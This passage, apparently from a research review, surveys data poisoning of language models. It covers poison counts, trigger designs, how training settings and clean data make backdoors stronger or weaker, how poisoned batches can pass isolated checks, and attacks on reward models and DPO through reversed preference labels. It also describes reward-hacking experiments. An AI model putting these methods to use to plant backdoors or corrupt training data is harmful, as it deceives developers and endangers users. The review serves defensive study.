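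The sweep doesn't rule out a moderate effect of clean data. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, and four runs per combination near the budget are too few to average out the effect of the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that two successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, so they don't estimate the chance of success for any single combination.

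Clean data did clearly affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful models took the extra action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2% limit. In this experiment, more clean data helped the attacker by keeping the behaviour tied to its trigger.

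*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an attack meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal parts of its training data. It kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and increased the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The rate at which the model reproduced training examples almost word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one setting and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another, so adding clean data had little effect over this fourfold range. But the test used only one poison count, so it can't show whether the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack changed.

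### An attack that depended on the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the contrary result. Their attack gives a model a lasting preference for some person, country or religion through training answers that never mention it. The relevant experiment used no trigger. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples, with Catholicism as the target, and then asked the model, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite thing of some kind.

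At a poison rate of 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Draganov and colleagues conclude that the percentage of poisoned examples determines whether an attack succeeds, and they explicitly contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding.

The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. In a backdoor attack, the trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the model can learn one behaviour for each case. Draganov and colleagues' attack was meant to change how the model responds to ordinary questions. The clean examples train the model to respond differently to those same kinds of questions, so the proportions of clean and poisoned data should matter. The same reasoning applies to the general loss of quality in Halder and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

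That explanation is plausible but untested, because the attacks differ in more than the trigger. Draganov and colleagues used thousands of poisoned examples, far more than the 50 to 90 of the German-answer task, and each one carried only a faint hint of the attacker's aim. Their dataset size varied only twofold. This attack may also have a minimum count that all of these runs exceeded. The choice of prompts also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, the model named Catholicism more than half the time, while 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts produced a rate below 20%. To isolate the trigger's role, someone would have to dilute the same poisoned answers with the same clean data, once with a trigger and once without.

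*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) found a similar effect outside language models. It attacked a world model, which predicts the results of an agent's actions, in a simulated walking task. The damage was again a general decline in performance. With the number of poisoned records fixed at 500, adding clean data to grow the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 records made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it.

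## How learning rate, data order and later training change the number

The German-answer experiments needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples under one training recipe, which Souly and colleagues held fixed while they varied the amount of clean data. When they varied the recipe instead, the number needed changed considerably more than it had when the dataset grew a hundredfold. The "near-constant" number in their title is therefore constant only when the training recipe stays the same.

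### Learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. OpenAI's fine-tuning service has a multiplier for it, which Souly and colleagues set to 2 in the main German-answer runs. They then tried multipliers from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The attack success rate passed 80% with 90 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 1 and with 20 at a multiplier of 16.

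The sixteenfold cut in learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed 4.5-fold, while the hundredfold growth in clean data changed it at most 1.8-fold. The increase was still much less than proportional. If halving the learning rate halved what the model learned from each example, the number would have risen from 20 to 320.

Llama behaved similarly on the harmful-request task. With 10,000 examples in the set, the attack reached a high ASR at a range of learning rates but needed more poisoned examples at the lower ones. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that harmfulness after fine-tuning on partly harmful data tended to rise with the poison rate, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

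The learning rate alone could therefore explain a two- or threefold difference in how many poisoned examples two models need, which matters for any claim that larger models need fewer.

### Repeated passes

Each extra pass through the data shows the model every poisoned example again. In Clarke and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, ten passes through a dataset worked nearly as well as one pass through a dataset ten times larger. The poison was faint, consisting of lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to speak German, and the trigger was a user's name. One pass through 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples gave an average ASR of 84%. Ten passes through 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, which took almost the same number of updates, gave 72% in one set of three runs and 77% in another.

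In another of their experiments, which trained Gemma-3-4b-it on poisoned examples alone, repeating the examples more often did not make up for having fewer of them. Fifty passes through 15,000 examples produced no German answers in any of three runs. Ten passes through 75,000, with the same number of exposures and updates, produced an average peak ASR of 52%. Multiplying the poison count by the number of passes is therefore not a reliable way to compare experiments.

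Whether a small number of poisoned examples appears to work can also depend on the number of training passes. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them word by word. The teacher had a backdoor, and the training set contained 10 prompts with its trigger and 1,000 clean ones. When teacher and student both had 3 billion parameters, the student's ASR was near zero after eight passes and about 67% after sixteen. When both had 7 billion, the student's ASR reached 27%, with most of the increase in the last two passes.

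Ten poisoned examples seemed too few after eight passes but were enough with more passes. When the teacher was larger than the student, however, 10 poisoned prompts had almost no effect even after sixteen passes. These counts aren't comparable with those for SFT, because the backdoored teacher supplies the bad behaviour and the poisoned prompts only elicit it.

### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

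Random shuffling spreads the poisoned examples throughout training. Souly and colleagues also tried putting all of Llama's poisoned examples, together with the matching refusals, at the start or end of training. They used sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples and repeated the comparison with a steadily falling learning rate.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
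|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective, with results similar to those at a constant rate |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 poisoned examples or more | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

The falling learning rate protects the model against late poison because examples seen near the end of training change the model little. If 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals come at the end of a 10,000-example set, all the poison arrives in the last 2% of training, when a learning rate that declines linearly to zero is at most 2% of its starting value.

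At the constant learning rate, twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end. This is odd, because poison at the end has no clean training after it to weaken the backdoor. Early poison was mostly ineffective, so the backdoor that survived was presumably weak. Souly and colleagues infer that the clean examples made the backdoor harder to install but did not fully remove one that was already there. Consistent with this, late poison needed fewer examples in the smaller set, where less clean training came before it. The researchers suggest that clean training shifts the model's parameters so that the behaviour becomes harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation.

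When the poison came late in training, the amount of clean data did affect the number of poisoned examples needed, unlike in the shuffled experiments. But more clean training did not make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, noticeably more resistant. Souly and colleagues took versions of it from three points in pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three reached a high ASR after four batches.

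### How many updates contain poison

Each training update averages over a batch of examples, and Souly and colleagues used Pythia to test whether it matters how poisoned examples are distributed across batches. They used batches of 1,024 examples and varied both the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every update, every second update or every fifth update).

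The spacing between poisoned batches had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, but packing more poisoned examples into each batch increased it. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. About 2,000 poisoned examples supply 20 such updates at 10% density but only four at 50%. Examples that teach the same thing push the parameters in much the same direction, so adding more of them to one batch helps less than another update, which starts from an already changed model. The extra examples still help a little, since denser batches needed slightly fewer updates.

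The same arithmetic may explain why the attack on Llama was less effective when the poisoned examples were bunched together. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so they affected only about two updates. If the 20 poisoned examples were shuffled through 10,000 examples, they would fall in nearly 20 different updates. This doesn't explain why placing them at the start of training gave a different result from placing them at the end, since they were equally bunched in both cases.

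Smaller batches hurt the attacker in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the number of poisoned updates isn't all that matters. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, although they made more updates than the runs with larger batches. One of the three runs with batches of 128 reached 30%. With batches of 256, which held slightly more than one poisoned example on average, two of the three runs reached 24%.

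The German-answer attack on GPT-3.5-turbo worked with a batch size of one and fewer than one poisoned update in a thousand, so an attack doesn't always need about one poisoned example per batch. Its poisoned answers were openly in German, whereas Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers contained only a faint trace of the behaviour. Clean updates might more easily undo a faint trace, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying the batch size for both kinds of poison.

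The optimizer, the rule that turns each batch into an update, affected the faint poison even more. Clarke and colleagues normally used AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter. When they trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead, the model never answered triggered prompts in German.

### Clean training afterwards

Early poison fails mainly because of the clean training that follows it. When Llama went on to train on 100,000 clean examples, ASR fell to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples it had seen first. But mixing the poison into 100,000 clean examples barely weakened the attack. A likely reason is that shuffled poison keeps renewing the backdoor. If 50 poisoned examples are scattered at random through 100,000, the last one comes on average about 2,000 examples before the end, leaving only about 60 updates of purely clean training.

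The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends on whether the behaviour must only be present at the end of the poisoned training or must also survive a stated amount of further training. For Llama, no number that Souly and colleagues tried made the behaviour survive 100,000 later clean examples. The 50 to 90 examples in the German-answer task are only the number needed to implant the behaviour. This matters because developers usually follow SFT with preference training and reinforcement learning.

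Training that contradicts the behaviour weakens it with far less data. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models they had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000, and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. This stood in for safety training, which teaches a model to give good answers to bad requests. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples cut ASR sharply, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but the researchers did know which behaviour to correct.

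Pythia lost its backdoor more slowly when training resumed on ordinary pretraining text. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so most of the loss came early. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, which made the weakened backdoor harder to notice. In a separate comparison, models trained on different mixtures of poison all reached nearly 100% ASR, but their ASR then fell at different rates. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 updates. ASR at the end of poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

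### Survival in agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found similar results for agents that act on a computer in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They started with three coding models whose backdoors worked on all 100 test prompts, and trained them as an unsuspecting developer might. After 3,000 updates of clean SFT, ASR was 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion, with no steady trend by size. After subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. This second stage had no clear effect, since a change of one percentage point is a single answer out of 100.

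Backdoors that were initially stronger survived clean training better. Strength was measured by the probability the model assigned to the attacker's response, which can keep rising after ASR has reached 100%. Zhan and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR after clean training from 20% to 74% by strengthening its backdoor beforehand. However, their attacker controls the whole model before the developer receives it, and someone who can only contribute training examples has fewer ways to strengthen a backdoor.

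*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning works as a defence as mixed. Attackers prepare their backdoors in different ways, which may partly explain this. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor designed to last still had an attack success rate of 100% after two rounds of clean fine-tuning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

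Clean post-training can also leave a backdoor from pretraining almost unchanged. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measured how often at least one of 32 attempts at a triggered prompt produced the attacker's command, which gives a higher figure than scoring single attempts. For a model with 4 billion parameters and a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, the rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The poison in these runs made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. In single runs with less poison, the attack success rate stayed above zero down to 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens, which is the length of roughly 300 of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

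### More complex behaviours

Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to corrupt their agent, while Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 for the German answers. This is the best-known sign that complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. The number of passes through the data can't explain the gap, because Pallakonda and colleagues made two and Souly and colleagues made only one. But the agent was corrupted by training a small set of added parameters at its own learning rate, and its trigger was a year in a date, which is less conspicuous than an odd phrase. Either difference could have raised the count even if the behaviour itself was no harder to learn.

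Yan and colleagues' experiments on Alpaca are a better comparison, since the model and the dataset size stayed the same. There too, the code attack needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as the Biden attack to have a clear effect. This suggests that the number needed depends a good deal on the behaviour, although complexity may not be the right name for the difference, since the inserted line was simple.

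Even a tenfold gap between behaviours needs some caution if each behaviour was tested with only one selection of poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tested LLaMA-3-8B with the same clean data, trigger, behaviour and poison count, changing only which examples from a common pool carried the poison. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

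## When clean data strengthens the poison

In most experiments that varied the amount of clean data, adding more either made little difference to the backdoor or weakened it. But Clarke and colleagues found a case where poisoned examples had no measurable effect when a model trained on them alone, yet produced a strong backdoor when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same task. They call this homeopathic learning, after the homeopaths' belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

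### Number lists for a user named Michael

In the training task, a user gives a list of numbers and asks for more, and the model replies with a list. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and gave it requests from a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contain no German. The same model wrote the clean examples without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and gave it everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

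After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. As Clarke and colleagues added clean lists, it answered users named Michael in German more often, and the attack success rate was 72.0% with 100,000 clean lists. It gave no German answers to users with other names or no name.

More clean data also means more training updates, which might have caused the effect. To check, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 updates, as many as the largest mixture took, and ASR stayed at 0%. A shortage of poisoned examples doesn't explain the low ASR either. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, ASR never exceeded 4.0% in any run, and the model gave its few German answers about as often for names it had never seen in training as for Michael.

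The researchers also varied the poison rate while keeping the dataset at 30,000 examples and the number of updates constant. ASR was zero when all the data was clean, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison (9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean examples), and fell back to zero when all the data was poisoned. Replacing the clean examples with more poison therefore removed the backdoor completely. The exact peak is uncertain because a second set of runs reached only 36.7% at 30% poison and had its highest average, 46.0%, at 35%.

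The smaller Gemma-3-4b-it showed the same effect. With 15,000 poisoned examples, its ASR rose from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the largest amount. With enough poisoned examples, however, Gemma needed no clean data. Trained on poisoned examples alone, it reached an average peak ASR of 26% with 50,000, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000, and it still answered other users in English. Clean data was therefore necessary only from a few thousand to about 50,000 poisoned examples for Gemma, and from about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen.

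### Birds, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Number lists are an odd way to transmit a language preference, and the method is known to need a teacher and student that start from the same model. The next three experiments don't depend on a shared starting model.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Earlier work had shown that such answers can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated questions. When trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. But the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A researcher checked 220 answers that it had marked as showing the persona, from other runs with Gemma, and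 found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. If the same proportion held for Qwen, the 71.9% would fall to about 40%, which is still a large rise.

Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned example paired a hacked answer with an inoculation prompt, an explicit instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts so that a model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and avoid it otherwise. Clarke and colleagues then asked questions unrelated to the tasks and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice or fantasies of total control. Under the inoculation prompt, Qwen3-8B gave such answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on 970 poisoned examples. After training on 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate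 was 15.7%, although it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. A harmless prompt with similar wording led to a rate of 9.5%, so the backdoor was not very specific to its trigger.

The last experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all 7, and mixed them with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested the classifier on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, though they had never poisoned those digits in training. It classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

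On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, by contrast, the poison worked without any clean images of those digits, but the classifier also called 83.5% of them 7 when they had no patch. Clean images removed those errors, so that only the patch triggered a 7. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this narrowing effect in much larger models in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

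### Dividing the behaviour between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Because the two always occur together, the poisoned data alone can't show which one the German trait depends on. If training attaches the trait to the task, nobody will notice it in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so training on them shifts the association from the task to the name.

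The model is a ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large coefficients. Let the full strength of the trait in the poisoned examples be 1, and let t and g be the parts that the regression assigns to the task and the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and leaving out random noise, the fit minimises:

n_p × (1 − t − g)² + q × n_c × t² + a × t² + c × g²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where the task occurs without the trait and t should be zero. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole prompt and reply,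 while the trigger is a single name, so a smaller coefficient on the task feature can produce the same change in the output.

At the minimum, a small change in t or g makes no difference to the total, which gives the solution in three steps:

1. Varying g gives n_p × (1 − t − g) = c × g, so the part of the trait that the model fails to learn is c × g / n_p.
2. Varying t gives n_p × (1 − t − g) = (a + q × n_c) × t. Combined with step 1, this makes t equal to c × g / (a + q × n_c).
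3. The trigger's part, the task's part and the unlearned part add up to 1, so g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

The table uses this formula with Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and clean data of exactly the same kind (q = 1).

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part assigned to the trigger | Part assigned to the task | Part not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
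| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 69% | 10% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Without clean data, the task's share of the trait is 30 times the trigger's, and adding more poison doesn't change that ratio. Ten thousand clean examples are enough to make the trigger's share larger than the task's. These figures don't predict the attack success rate (ASR), because the theory assumes only that ASR rises with the trigger's share.

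Measurements inside two of the trained models fit this account fairly well. An explicit instruction to speak German shifted the model's internal state by 736 units, and the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it in the same direction. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, too little to change the language of the answers. In the model trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the shift was 600 units for Michael and hardly any for other names.

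The regression also can't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone, because the formula keeps the trigger's part near 3% however much poison there is. And it wrongly implies that adding more of both kinds of data always strengthens the poison. In an experiment with a deliberately misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

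Even so, it suggests that homeopathic learning should appear when the test prompts differ from the poisoned examples. In all four experiments, the researchers tested the model on something other than the poisoned task: conversation instead of number lists, general questions instead of bird names or gradable exercises, and digits they had not poisoned. If the test prompts had resembled the poisoned examples, a trait attached to the task would have shown up anyway, as it did for the digits 0 to 4. In the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues, both the poisoned examples and the test prompts were harmful requests. On this account, clean data should mainly stop the model from complying when the trigger is absent, and the attack should work without clean data. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

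### Which clean data works

Clean data strengthens the backdoor when it is contrastive, meaning that it resembles the poisoned examples in task and format but lacks the trigger and the attacker's behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, ASR fell to 0%. When they replaced half, it fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the instruction answers. The unrelated data therefore weakened the backdoor but did not cancel the effect of the remaining contrastive examples.

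The attack also needed a trigger. Removing the names from every example reduced ASR to zero in all nine settings the researchers tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

In the bird experiment, clean examples strengthened the poison most when they closely matched the poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, Qwen3-8B showed the old-fashioned persona in 60.1% of answers when the clean examples gave modern names for the same birds, and in 41.0% when they gave modern names for other birds. General instruction data had no effect.

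The reward-hacking experiment was less strict about the match. In the table, every mixture contains 20% poison.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

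General instructions seem to have provided some contrast here, perhaps because the poisoned tasks were also varied, including both writing and coding. The results for science questions and word problems are too close to 6.7% for us to conclude much from them.

Even good contrastive data doesn't make every trigger work. Clarke and colleagues trained one model on five names at once, each paired with a different language. The model learned all five pairings when the names suggested the languages, such as Pierre for French, but only German and French when the names were common American ones. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, poisoned and clean examples together made models more favorable toward Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but the researchers could not make a model more favorable toward Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism.

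### A minimum count remains

The attacker still needs a certain number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. Clarke and colleagues measured these rates, averaged over three runs, on Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128.

| Poisoned examples | ASR at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Reaching 50% ASR under these conditions therefore takes between 650 and 1,500 poisoned examples. Without clean data, it takes more than 100,000, if it is possible at all. No other change in training conditions covered so far has changed the number needed by nearly as large a factor.

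Once there is enough clean data to provide contrast, the attack's success again depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, peak ASR stayed between 42% and 62% at every clean count tested, up to 400,000. Likewise, in the regression, the term containing n_c shrinks towards zero as n_c grows, and the trigger's share approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With the illustrative constants, assigning half of the trait to the trigger takes about 1,520 poisoned examples when there are 100,000 clean ones, and at least 1,500 however many clean ones there are.

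When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum needed, too much clean data weakened the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, two runs with 25,000 clean examples reached peak attack success rates of 10% and 24%, while two runs with 200,000 reached only 0% and 2%. In the larger dataset, most batches contained no poisoned examples.

The fixed-count result therefore needs an extra condition, that the clean data already supplies contrast. Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as clean data grows from that point, and their harmful-request experiments always included a matching refusal for each poisoned example. They did not test what happens without that contrast. For backdoors like Clarke and colleagues', the number needed first falls steeply as contrastive data is added, then levels off. The fixed-share hypothesis predicts that the number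 rises with the amount of clean data, so these results do not support it.

It is unclear how often the steep part matters in practice. Apart from the digit classifier, the evidence comes from two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from poison the researchers built for the purpose. In nearly all the language-model runs, they trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs but later vanished in six. They also found no homeopathic learning with a dataset of risky financial advice, because 200 or more poisoned examples were already effective on their own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues' own summary of the work, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), says only that clean examples "can sometimes" strengthen poison.

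### Testing a suspect batch on its own

Suppose a developer doesn't trust 5,000 number lists from a contractor, so they fine-tune a spare model on the batch to see whether it misbehaves. If the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, the spare model would answer every question in English. The developer might then add the batch to 100,000 similar lists and get a model that answers Michael in German. Mixing the batch with ordinary instruction data before the test wouldn't have helped, since that mixture also gave 0% German answers. Mixing it with clean examples of the same task would make the check more sensitive, but the developer would still need test prompts that include the trigger, which they don't know.

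The same problem can arise without an attacker. If a developer adds an inoculation prompt only to examples of reward hacking, and also trains on similar examples with neither the prompt nor the hacking, the prompt may become a trigger for reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train production models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing data from several sources, developers remove or standardise features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, but they have not tested this.

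Later training can also strengthen poison that looks harmless at first, by a different mechanism. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After SFT, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on unmodified data then raised the success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others. The attacker's tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, and training reinforced this behaviour. In earlier experiments, by contrast, clean SFT had nearly erased some of the backdoors.

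## Poisoned preference comparisons

An attacker who labels preference data can poison it without writing any harmful text. In the most studied attack, they add a trigger to a prompt and swap the labels on its two answers, so that the more harmful one is marked as preferred. Three research groups have tried this on the same public dataset, Anthropic's harmless-base, which holds 42,537 comparisons between a more and a less harmful answer. Reversing 212 comparisons was enough to corrupt a reward model. For models trained with DPO, the attack took about 640 reversed comparisons to pass a 90% attack success rate in the newest study. For models trained by reinforcement learning against a corrupted reward model, it took about 2,100 in one study and failed with that many in another.

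### Reward models

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how often a reward model scores the less harmful answer higher. Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 73.3% of test prompts containing the trigger. With 212 reversed comparisons (0.5%), the figure fell to 42.5%, so the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. The figure fell to 38.2% with 1,276 reversed comparisons and 28.2% with 2,127, but doubling that last number lowered it by only one more point. A 13-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

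The first 212 reversed comparisons caused two-thirds of the total drop in accuracy on prompts with the trigger. No smaller number was tested, so far fewer might be enough to push that accuracy below 50%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% however many comparisons were reversed, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary comparisons would have noticed nothing wrong.

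In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new comparisons instead of reversing old ones, and used no trigger. They wanted an assistant to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone. They added 2,000 comparisons to a set of about 44,000 and 3,500 to a set of about 349,000 drawn from Reddit. Reward models trained on the smaller poisoned set scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally preferred in 87.8% of cases, compared with 22.2% for models trained on the clean version. For the larger set, the rate was 89.8%, compared with 64.7% for the clean version.

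### How reinforcement learning can weaken the poison

A corrupted reward model doesn't necessarily produce a corrupted assistant. Rando and Tramèr used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, to train assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters against their poisoned reward models. The backdoor appeared in the assistants only once they had reversed 2,127 comparisons (5%), ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. An attack limited to prompts about murder succeeded with 1,276 reversed comparisons, but it had little effect on other topics.

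The poison has to get through four steps to reach the assistant:

1. The reward model has to learn the trigger well. After 212 reversed comparisons, it scored the harmful answer higher for 57.5% of triggered prompts, so it would have rewarded harm only slightly more often than safety. After 2,127, the figure was 71.8%.
2. The assistant has to meet the trigger during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the prompts from the preference data, so that at a 5% poison rate one prompt in 20 carries the trigger. With fresh prompts, the assistant would never see it.
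3. The assistant has to write a harmful answer itself. The attacker controlled the labels in the preference data but has no control over these new answers. If the assistant refuses every time, the reward model has only refusals to score.
4. The extra reward has to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

The attack can fail completely if the assistant doesn't produce the target behaviour itself during training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests before running PPO. When that SFT data was clean, even 2,127 reversed comparisons left ASR near zero. With Llama 3 8B, also poisoning about 22 of the 4,500 refusals in the SFT data made the answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful, probably because the poisoned SFT model sometimes complied and gave the corrupted reward model something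 to reinforce. The SFT poison didn't work alone, because PPO with a clean reward model removed its effect. The attack failed on Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tried, even when they poisoned the SFT data and reversed 10% of the comparisons.

Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned data in SFT, but they state that their attack works without it. The two studies therefore disagree on whether about 2,100 reversed comparisons are enough on their own. The 4,500 refusals may have made Sanderson and colleagues' models less likely to give a harmful answer by chance, but neither study tested this.

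Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate how often the behaviour has to appear before reinforcement learning begins. In their version of reinforcement learning, the assistant writes 32 answers to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward. Every attack succeeded when the SFT model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. A threshold of this size is plausible because, if each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, a batch of 32 contains at least one such answer about 83% of the time. At 0.1%, it would do so only 3% of the time, and the reward model would rarely have a mention to select.

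Once the SFT model produced enough of these answers, reinforcement learning strengthened the poison's effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the SFT data. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased over three rounds and ended at 10% of answers or more, and 18 of their 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive tone, the mentions reached at least 95% of answers.

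Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no preference data. A program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reversed preference labels therefore can't affect this training. An attacker can still poison its other training data, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small amount of poisoned data is enough to make a model stop refusing requests when the trigger is present.

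### Direct preference optimization

DPO removes most of these obstacles, since it has no separate reward model and the harmful answer is already in the poisoned comparison.

Sanderson and colleagues reversed randomly chosen comparisons and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the data with DPO, after clean SFT. The attack success rate was 92.8% with 638 reversed comparisons (1.5% of the data) and 100% with 851 (2%). Both amounts are less than half of what Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO.

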